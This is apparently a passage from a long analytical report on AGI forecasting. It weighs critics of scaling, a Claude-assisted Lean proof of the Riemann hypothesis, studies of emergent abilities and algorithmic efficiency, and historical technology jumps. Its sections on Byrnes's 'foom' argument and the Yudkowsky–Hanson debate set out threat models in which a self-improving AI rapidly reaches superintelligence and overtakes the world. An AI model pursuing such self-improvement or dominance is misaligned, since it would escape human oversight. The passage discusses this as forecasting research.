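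The usual reply is that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers already lets models learn from results. However, this learning happens only during training. If a client asks a company's AI bookkeeper for invoices in euros, the bookkeeper can save a note and read it next time. It is less clear that notes can store a skill, such as handling a client who always disputes the bill. A developer could narrow this gap without a new paradigm by retraining the model every month on the experience of all its copies.

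Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He likened today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best, and people to a student who practises for 100 hours, does well and goes on to have the better career. Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people to learn seeing and moving quickly, but points out that they also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, though their distant ancestors did neither.

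The best evidence against Sutskever is probably GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But a small game with fixed rules is much easier to learn than a profession. Sutskever also said scaling would keep bringing improvements while something important remained missing, so rising scores on the Epoch index are consistent with his view.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made the most explicit predictions of failure. He thinks neural networks lack reliable abstraction, the ability to learn a rule and apply it to cases unlike the training examples. In the 1990s, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. Given the odd number 1111, it tended to answer 1110. A person would have inferred that the task was to copy every digit. Marcus has long proposed combining neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols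 by explicit rules, as ordinary computer programs do.

In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the gains on the Epoch index and METR's tests followed. Marcus replies that much of this progress came from giving models symbolic tools, such as programming languages and proof checkers. That is partly right, but developers added these tools without changing the basic architecture, and the models learned to write the programs themselves. If symbolic tools were the missing idea, developers found it fairly soon and it caused no sudden takeoff.

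In March 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would bet that researchers had yet to find an architecture that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on its predecessor. But he suggested that current models might be able to help find it. His bet is also weaker than a claim that AGI requires a new architecture, since transformers might still reach AGI less efficiently.

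Some investors are backing the critics. A 2025 funding round valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, though it had not released a product. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is building world models and raised about $1 billion in early 2026. David Silver, who wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) with Sutton, left Google DeepMind to start a company based on reinforcement learning. These are large investments for new companies, but Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $1 billion roughly every 12 hours in 2026.

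The critics predicted that language models would lack certain abilities, and later models acquired many of them. This record should lower confidence in the critics' predictions about particular tasks. It also suggests that forecasters should not assume a weakness will last just because the explanation for it is convincing. Something may still be missing, however, because models remain weak at learning on the job and at judgment in open-ended work.

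### The Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is the best available test of the strongest sceptical view, that current systems cannot make conceptual leaps.

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. If so, the number of primes up to any number X never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √X. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the example of the primes below a million, where √X is 1,000. There are 78,498 of them and the estimate is about 78,627, a difference of 129.

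On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had developed with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. The proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 modules, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, certified the proof the next day.

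A computer-checked proof can still fail if the checker has a bug or the code proves something other than the famous statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities guarded against bugs by running several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. They also used two tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the version of the statement already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems relied on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, unwire.hk reports. A physics student's widely shared "debunking" did not change the verdict, and Singal (2026) notes in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that the experts' checks have held up.

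The proof also shows where LeCun's argument about accumulating errors fails. A model that made one mistake in every million lines and never corrected any would have about a 4 in 100 million chance of writing 17 million lines without an error. Claude and Alpöge could produce an error-free proof of that length because Lean rejects wrong steps and a model can then try again. Small errors need not accumulate when something catches them. They remain a problem in work such as business strategy, where a mistake may not show for a year.

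The checkers established that the theorem is true, but they could not determine whether the proof contains new ideas or who had them. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes the fullest account, a short note by Alpöge. The proof adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for an easier version of the hypothesis, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of points on a curve by building a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has ten repeated zeros at every point, there can be at most ten points. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, which they cannot do with whole numbers.

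Alpöge wrote that he planned to combine two ideas from a simplified "toy" setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. There he and Claude used theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, so that each lift imitated one repetition of a zero. Claude proposed chaining √X lifts to count primes up to X, which means a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians, and said Claude made tens of others like it.

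Alpöge was an unusually qualified partner. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he finished at the top of his class at Harvard and told an interviewer after graduating that he dreamed of solving this problem. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared Alpöge and the AI to a skilful jockey on a fast horse. But Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered all the mathematics involved, so he cannot have supplied every important step himself.

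An earlier attempt gives some idea of how much Alpöge's contribution mattered. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged at the time that the problem was no closer to a solution. Three months later, Claude and Alpöge had a proof. Alpöge's guidance may explain the difference, but there are other possible explanations. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that he used an internal version of Claude, which may have been stronger than the August version. OpenAI had also announced on 6 October that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros from a narrower region. Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement that day about Stepanov's method,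 so part of his starting point may have come from a model.

### Whether the proof was a conceptual leap

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Either he was right and a model helped to produce such an advance, or one of the world's leading mathematicians misjudged which problems need a conceptual leap, and critics of language models could be making the same mistake about AGI. Both possibilities weaken the strongest sceptical view. A sceptic can still answer that the leap was Alpöge's, and his note does not rule that out.

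Mathematicians do not yet know which possibility is correct. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's October proof mostly combined ideas people had already toyed with, while the new one seemed at first glance to use "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it too early to tell whether the new proof was a deep conceptual advance or a very large assembly of existing techniques. Alpöge considered Claude's explanation in ordinary language unreadable and did not release it. Datta reports that one team cut the proof to some 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, so it may be simpler than it looks. If the shorter version holds up, people may be able to find the central ideas fairly soon.

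A leap in AI's mathematical ability might still not carry over to AI research. Riemann had stated his conjecture precisely, so Alpöge and Claude knew what they had to prove, and Lean could check their progress. A researcher looking for a better learning method has no such statement. She has to decide which weakness matters, devise a method that might fix it, and train a model to test it. Small tests can mislead her, because a method that beats existing ones on a small model may do worse than they do on a large one. If her first version does worse than a highly tuned transformer, she also has to judge whether the idea is bad or needs more work. METR's finding that models designed no useful AI evaluations suggests that they were still poor at this kind of judgment.

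Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about advanced AI for decades, draws the more worrying conclusion, quoted by thezvi, that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested, including the work of improving AI. This is plausible for much of AI research, because a developer can measure whether a change makes training cheaper or raises a test score, and can let models try thousands of changes. The proof makes fast automated refinement of the current method look more likely. It is weaker evidence that models could find a new paradigm, since a human chose the promising direction in this case.

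### Byrnes's argument for a jump

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that if AGI does need a new idea, that idea would take the world by surprise. "Foom" is slang for an explosive rise in ability.

People can found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without outside help. Byrnes believes language models will never manage this, though he says he does not argue for that claim in the essay. Since people can do it, some learning method must be capable of it, and Byrnes thinks that method is fairly simple. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the human genome, which has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits per letter, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The cortex, where Byrnes thinks most of human intelligence comes from, consists of roughly 100 million similar units. With this one design,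 people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

Byrnes also claims that the method would need very little compute. He guesses, based on his views about what the brain calculates, that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and even train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that.

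Byrnes then argues that it would take little research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in essentially every field. Language models became useful long before they could match an expert because they imitate human writing. A system that learned everything for itself would have no such head start. It would look useless for a long time, and by the time it could do valuable work, it would already be able to go further. He compares this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started chess with random moves in 2017 and, after four hours of training, had passed the level of human players and overtaken one of the best chess programs.

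Byrnes estimates that the last stretch would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 years of calendar time. It could happen within a single training run. Developers could give the system more neurons, run it faster or make copies, so it would not have to redesign itself. Byrnes is less certain about when this stretch will start, and guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

The brain shows that a better learning method is possible, since people learn from far less text than language models and use about 20 watts. It is weaker evidence that such a method would improve quickly. A programmer can write the basic code of a transformer in a few hundred lines, far less than the human genome's 750 megabytes, yet transformers took years of ever larger training runs to become useful. A simple method can therefore improve slowly. Byrnes's reply depends on the difference between imitating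 people and learning independently, and AlphaZero is not a very close match for independent learning. DeepMind gave it thousands of specialised chips and a game with exact rules. It could play millions of times and always find out who won, whereas a system learning to run a business would have to wait much longer for results.

Events since 2025 have also cast doubt on Byrnes's supporting claim that language models would remain research aids comparable to programming libraries and search engines, and would never become anything like autonomous researchers. Alpöge still steered the work, but the model proposed the decisive step in a proof, which no search engine has done. If language models keep improving as researchers, they may find the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts this but says it would hardly affect his concern, which is about what happens after the discovery.

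### Hardware overhang and human evolution

A hardware overhang would make any jump larger, because a new method that needs little compute could run on all the existing chips at once. If each chip and its cooling use 2 kilowatts, the 946-megawatt Colossus 2 data centre can hold nearly half a million chips, each at least as fast for this work as a gaming card. Byrnes's estimate implies that each chip could run one human-level AI, so the data centre's owner could run nearly half a million of them as soon as the method worked. Byrnes thinks the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions.

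Investment in scaling makes this stock larger, even if scaling itself fails. So a forecaster who expects today's methods to stall after several more years of construction should expect a bigger jump from a later breakthrough than a forecaster who expects them to stall now. The overhang matters less if the new method cannot make good use of the chips, which were built for large batches of similar calculations. A system that learned mainly by trying things in the physical world might spend most of its time waiting for results.

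Human evolution provides another argument for a jump. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, which is a short time for evolution. The two genomes differ in only about 1% of the letters that can be matched, and a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Yet chimpanzees make only simple tools, such as sticks for catching termites, and humans have travelled to the moon. If a few small changes to the brain caused that difference in ability, a few small changes to an AI system might cause a similar jump.

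Paul Christiano answered this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He pointed out that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and hardly at all for science or technology. Once those abilities began to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, evolution improved them quickly. AI companies have tried to make their systems useful from the start, so they should not expect to find a similarly large improvement that nobody had looked for.

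Much of the human advantage may also come from culture. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The groups did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and cause, but the children scored about twice as high on communication and learning from others. These skills let people build on the discoveries of earlier generations. Language models train on the written record of those discoveries, so they may already have made much of this jump. Byrnes replies that deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language without having learned one. A language model that had never seen any language would not invent one, which suggests to him that imitation is not central to human intelligence. But the Nicaraguan language developed in a community, as successive groups of children learned from one another.

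The comparison with apes can also support the scaling route. Neuron counts by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel suggest that the human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, has much the same proportions as other primate brains. If human intelligence came mainly from enlarging an existing brain design, that would favor building larger AI models.

### Whether worse versions would come first

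In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a small team could find a few deep insights, build an AI that improved itself, and overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought intelligence depends mostly on a huge stock of knowledge and skills, which many organisations would accumulate and trade, so no single project would pull far ahead. Language models partly support both views. One general architecture learned to write poems and computer programs, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but only after companies trained it on a large share of human knowledge and spent heavily on chips. Several companies have also stayed close to one another in capability, as Hanson's view would suggest.

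Christiano argues that a jump is unlikely because someone will probably build a slightly worse but already valuable AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one. Suppose a mature version of Byrnes's method could do a lawyer's work on one chip, while an earlier version needed a hundred. At $2 an hour per chip, the earlier version would cost $200 an hour, less than many lawyers charge. A company would sell it while working on a better one, which would give customers, competitors and governments time to notice.

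The same reasoning applies to the speed, size and number of copies that Byrnes expects to take AI past human level. Developers could use these advantages earlier, to reach human level with a method that was still worse than the brain. Fewer easy gains would then remain.

Byrnes answers that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that would let the new systems do impressive work but keep them from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. He cannot see what it would be. One candidate is slow feedback, since learning to manage people or develop drugs takes time because the results take time. Another is that a method that works in outline may need hundreds of small corrections before anyone can rely on it. Byrnes expects existing neuroscience papers to supply many of these corrections once researchers understand the brain's basic method. That might happen, but understanding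 a basic method can still leave a great deal of engineering work, as it would for engineers who knew how a bird flies and wanted to build one.

Christiano also doubts that such a profitable method could remain undiscovered. AI companies spend billions on research, so if a far better approach were within reach, somebody would probably have found at least part of it. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he lists some simple ideas that came surprisingly late, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also notes that the Riemann hypothesis has gone unsolved despite a million-dollar prize and the certainty of lasting fame, and he is not sure that even billions of dollars would have solved it.

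His example has since become evidence in the dispute. AI companies turned their models to mathematics, and the hypothesis was proved within a year and a half of his essay. This fits Christiano's view that heavy investment tends to uncover what is there to find. Weaker results also came first. Claude produced a related result in August, and OpenAI produced a quasi-Riemann proof in October. These gave experts some warning, but the final steps were fast and nearly everyone was still surprised. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035, according to thezvi.

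An earlier test slightly favoured Yudkowsky. In conversations published in 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability, so it should at least double the odds in favour of whatever view led to his forecast. That is a modest change for anyone who began with a strong opinion. The faster progress Christiano now expects would come from automated research rather than a hidden method.

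Results over the coming years will test Christiano's view more severely than Byrnes's. Christiano's argument implies that a new paradigm should produce useful but inferior systems for some time before it produces AGI. If AMI Labs or one of its rivals sells such systems and improves them over several years, a jump from that method becomes much less likely. Byrnes expects the decisive method to look unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence. A long period without promising results would therefore barely count against him, but it would also support him only weakly, because methods that never work produce no promising results either.

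## Experiments on sudden abilities and on the sources of efficiency gains

Christiano expects a new method to improve by degrees, while Byrnes expects it to look useless until shortly before it overtakes people. Nobody can test these predictions directly until such a method exists, but current language models provide evidence on two related questions. Researchers have measured whether particular abilities appear suddenly as models grow. They have also broken modern training methods into their components to find out whether efficiency improved through many small changes or a few large ones.

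### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large models did much better. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one test, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when the score jumped. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less scored no better than chance, and models trained with 30 to 50 times as much scored clearly above it.

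Some techniques worked only on large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, for example, did not help until training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP. A developer who tried this on a small model would have had good reason to drop it, yet the idea later led to reasoning models.

A test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is relevant to the choice between scaling and a breakthrough. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed trying a different architecture. As Wei and colleagues point out, Google then beat chance with PaLM, a model of the same general design trained with about eight times as much compute. Even GPT-3's developers had suspected the design when the model was merely too small.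 A score that stays flat as models grow is therefore weak evidence that AI needs a new idea, and equally weak evidence that scaling will work, because nobody could have told beforehand which flat scores would rise.

### How scoring can create a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If errors are independent and a model gets credit only when all 20 steps of a task are right, its score rises as follows.

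| Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 86% | 5% |
| 92% | 19% |
| 98% | 67% |

Accuracy per step rises by 6 points from each row to the next, but the first rise adds about 4 points to the success rate and the last adds nearly 50. A researcher who tested only the weakest and strongest models would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in scores without any chain of steps. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 24% and divides the rest equally among three wrong ones. Each wrong answer gets slightly over 25%, so the model picks one of them and scores zero. If the right answer's probability rises to 26%, the model gets full marks.

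Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance improved suddenly in the larger models when the whole answer had to be right, but improved smoothly with size when they counted wrong digits in the same answers. They also gave the models many more problems and found that even the small models were right more often than chance. Shorter tests had hidden this, since a model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on most tests of a hundred.

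The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, one for exact answers and one for multiple choice. On tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under the multiple-choice rule, the jumps disappeared when the researchers gave credit for the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

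Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that, on six of their tasks, small models were already giving the correct answers more probability while their scores stayed near chance. But this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

The jump can still matter to people who use the model. A tax return with one wrong step in 20 is of little use to a client, so for her the change from 5% to 67% makes a useless product useful. A product can therefore become useful suddenly without any new idea. The developer may see this coming by measuring accuracy per step, but a client who sees only finished work may not.

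### Whether jumps survive a smooth score

Later experiments found jumps that a smoother score did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports how models saved at different points during training performed on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. The researchers scored the models by accuracy and by two continuous measures based on the probability of the right answer. On all three measures, models began to improve only after their text-prediction error fell below a certain level. This shows that a skill can have a real threshold, although improvement beyond it may still be gradual.

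Most studies of this kind train one model at each size, because training is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines details such as a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had not.

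The share of models that succeeded rose fairly gradually with size. A single series of models can mislead, however. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes, and that successful models score 90 and failed ones 5. The average over many models climbs steadily from about 14 to 82. But a laboratory that trains one model at each size might get scores of 5, 5, 90, 90 and 90, and conclude that the skill appears suddenly at the third size.

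There was also a true threshold at three layers. Models with fewer layers did not learn the method, but some with three did. Most models succeeded only at sizes well above that, so a skill can become possible at a much smaller size than the one at which researchers usually see it.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of each model's worst error on any digit. They found the same pattern in real language models. Training many of those from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Alibaba's small Qwen models, reset the last layers to random values and trained them further on news and exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture of the two. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, runs of the smaller model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing.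 Every run of a model three times as large scored at roughly the guessing level or better. Ordinary text-prediction error, which scaling laws are used to forecast, formed a single smooth cluster instead of two groups.

This was a modest skill, since the models that scored near zero had mainly failed to answer in the required format. A third experiment, on grammar, comes closer to testing understanding. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler shortcut. Most models with six layers learned the correct rule and got every test sentence right, but some learned the shortcut and got every one wrong. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. The larger models were more consistent, but luck still influenced which rule they learned.

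Nobody has trained a leading model 80 times, so the role of luck at that scale is uncertain. If luck matters a lot, companies with similar budgets could end up with models that have different abilities. Suppose four companies each train one model, and each model independently has a 40% chance of learning some valuable skill. There is an 87% chance that at least one model learns it, but a less than 3% chance that all four do. A lucky company might appear to have made a breakthrough, but its rivals would have a good chance of catching up with their next models without learning any secret.

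*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the shape of a performance curve cannot settle whether an ability is new, so researchers should look inside the model for a mechanism that explains it. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei's team catalogued have not been tested this way.

Each of these jumps was in a single skill, whereas a breakthrough in Byrnes's sense would improve many skills at once. If a model acquires 200 skills one after another, each jumping from 0 to 100, its average score across them rises by half a point at a time. The steady rise of the Epoch index is therefore compatible with sudden gains on individual tasks, but makes it less likely that a recent model gained many skills at once.

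### Where the efficiency gains came from

Algorithmic progress raises a similar problem, because a smooth trend can come from a few large steps. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that developers needed about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to train a language model to the same performance. Many forecasters treat this gain as a steady flow of small improvements that will continue for years.

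Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find those improvements. They trained a small modern transformer and replaced one part at a time with an older version, a procedure called ablation. The parts included the methods for marking word order and for keeping the network's internal numbers in a stable range, and the optimiser, which adjusts the network's parameters. For each older part, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

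The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change from an older type of network, suggested that the modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as its predecessor, but a direct comparison found only a 7.9-fold gain. Including other studies' estimates for better data and other changes the researchers had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain was some 290 times larger.

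The researchers found a possible explanation when they trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. With ten times the compute, the transformer's reducible error fell by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%. A transformer without its newer parts improved almost as fast with added compute as the modern one. The small refinements had reduced the compute needed for training by a roughly fixed factor, while the benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers grew with compute.

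Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from these results to estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels. They divided the total gain for a typical notable model of 2023 into the shares below, which are shares of the logarithm because the gains multiply.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
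| Better balance of data and parameters | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and few earlier studies showed how best to train large LSTMs. If the difference between the two rates of improvement were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000. But the change of architecture and the better balance of data accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so the claim that a few changes mattered most is more certain than the total.

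The study supports the breakthrough route in one respect, since it suggests that most of the efficiency gain depended on one new architecture. It also helps show how large a jump such a change could bring. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 77-fold gain equals slightly less than two years of progress, and only a developer that can immediately move its largest training runs to the new method would gain that much.

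The smooth trend might continue without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers had kept one transformer design and only increased compute about fourfold a year, the historical rate, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would have grown by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer would not have grown. A forecaster who saw only the first figure could mistake the growing benefit of an old discovery for a series of new ones. If investment in compute slowed, that part of algorithmic progress would slow too.

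### Better data, and the range of yearly estimates

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

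Here too, the gains from new data and a new recipe overlapped. Using both improved efficiency by about 57% a year, or 15-fold over six years, far less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects.

This result is consistent with the ablation study because the two cover different periods. The transformer was already standard by 2019, so a comparison that starts then leaves out the switch to it, which was the largest step. Together, the studies suggest that a large change of architecture was followed by years in which better data contributed more than better recipes, at least for small models. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less in large models, which have the capacity for more mediocre text. They also think the main benefit of new recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which a test with small models cannot measure.

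Better data mostly supports the scaling route because developers don't need a new theory of learning to improve it. They can filter text in many ways and measure which version works best. AI systems could probably automate much of that work. But most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same stock of web pages, so filtering cannot improve them indefinitely.

Estimates of the overall yearly gain vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects studies of early training with central estimates from 3-fold to 16-fold a year and margins of error that together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. It gives a best guess of 10-fold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. Over five years, a 2-fold yearly gain would compound to 32-fold, and a 50-fold yearly gain to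 about 300 million-fold.

Estimates of efficiency gains vary partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers have few models to compare. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The two companies may have had different methods all along, in which case the comparison doesn't measure yearly progress. Treating the difference as one month of progress would imply that efficiency rises by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

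Estimates that agree can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that costs halve every six to eight months. Two are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running one. The post argues that the third mostly reflects distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. In an early case of distillation that Epoch AI describes, a small model kept 97% of a larger one's abilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the larger one. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so the saving mostly helps companies that are catching up.

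For forecasts of AGI, the source of efficiency gains may matter more than their exact rate. If most of the gains depend on larger training runs, a company whose AI systems took over its research could not speed up progress much without more hardware. The Epoch post rates an explosion driven by software alone as less likely than its author used to think, but still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year.

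### Why a small test can miss a large gain

If a method's advantage grows with scale, small-scale experiments will underestimate it. Suppose a new architecture is half as efficient as the transformer at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A laboratory that tests it only at 10¹⁹ FLOP will probably discard it. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it would be 32 times as efficient as the transformer, which is equal to about a year and a half of progress at a rate of tenfold per year.

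Ideas can also look good in small tests and fail in large ones. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many such ideas. Companies therefore need large experiments both to recognise good ideas and to reject bad ones. This counts against Byrnes's expectation that tens of thousands of groups could make the decisive discovery, unless the new method works well at small scale from the start. It also makes a large company more likely to be the first to know that such a method works.

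Such a company would probably have some warning. If it tested the imaginary architecture at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, it would see the relative efficiency rise from a half to one to two. If the trend held, the company could predict the jump from these tests, the largest of which would use a ten-thousandth of the full run's compute. Outsiders would learn of the jump only when the company published the results or released the model.

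## History: how often technologies, and AI itself, have jumped

To estimate how often jumps happen, forecasters start with the history of other technologies, where there are enough cases to count. Experiments on small models can show how a new method might produce a jump, but not how frequent jumps are.

### Counting jumps in 37 trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made the best-known count of such jumps between 2015 and 2020. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking people on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for good ideas and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It then looked for something to measure in each case, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day for the cotton gin. It found enough data for 37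 trends, though its final tables list 38.

They measured each jump as the number of years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it took. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new machine that raises it to 800 makes 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump robust only if the earlier trend was so clear that, in their judgment, the new point fell outside any reasonable continuation of it.

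Grace (2020) reported ten events that caused robust jumps of more than 100 years and five that caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the earlier data were too irregular for this to be remarkable. The ten events with jumps of more than 100 years were the first great Egyptian pyramid, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the German gun that shelled Paris in 1918, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than any before it.

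About a third of the trends had at least one large robust jump. In an average trend, the chance of such a jump in any one year was about 0.1%, but 14% of all progress came in these jumps. If a record rises by 100 metres in a thousand years, and 14 of those metres come in a single leap, a random year has a 0.1% chance of being the year of the leap, but a random height has a 14% chance of lying inside it. AGI is more like a height than a year, because it is a level of ability that AI would pass at some unknown date. A forecaster who relies on these data should therefore start with a chance nearer to 14% than to 0.1% that AI reaches AGI in such a jump, and then correct for how AI Impacts chose its trends.

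The jumps were most common in features that were not the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind had 32 jumps of more than a century, including the less clear ones. The six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product served its purpose had none. Six trends is a small sample, but the pattern fits Christiano's argument that jumps are rare where people are already working hard to improve what is being measured.

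### Nuclear weapons: a jump in power but not in price

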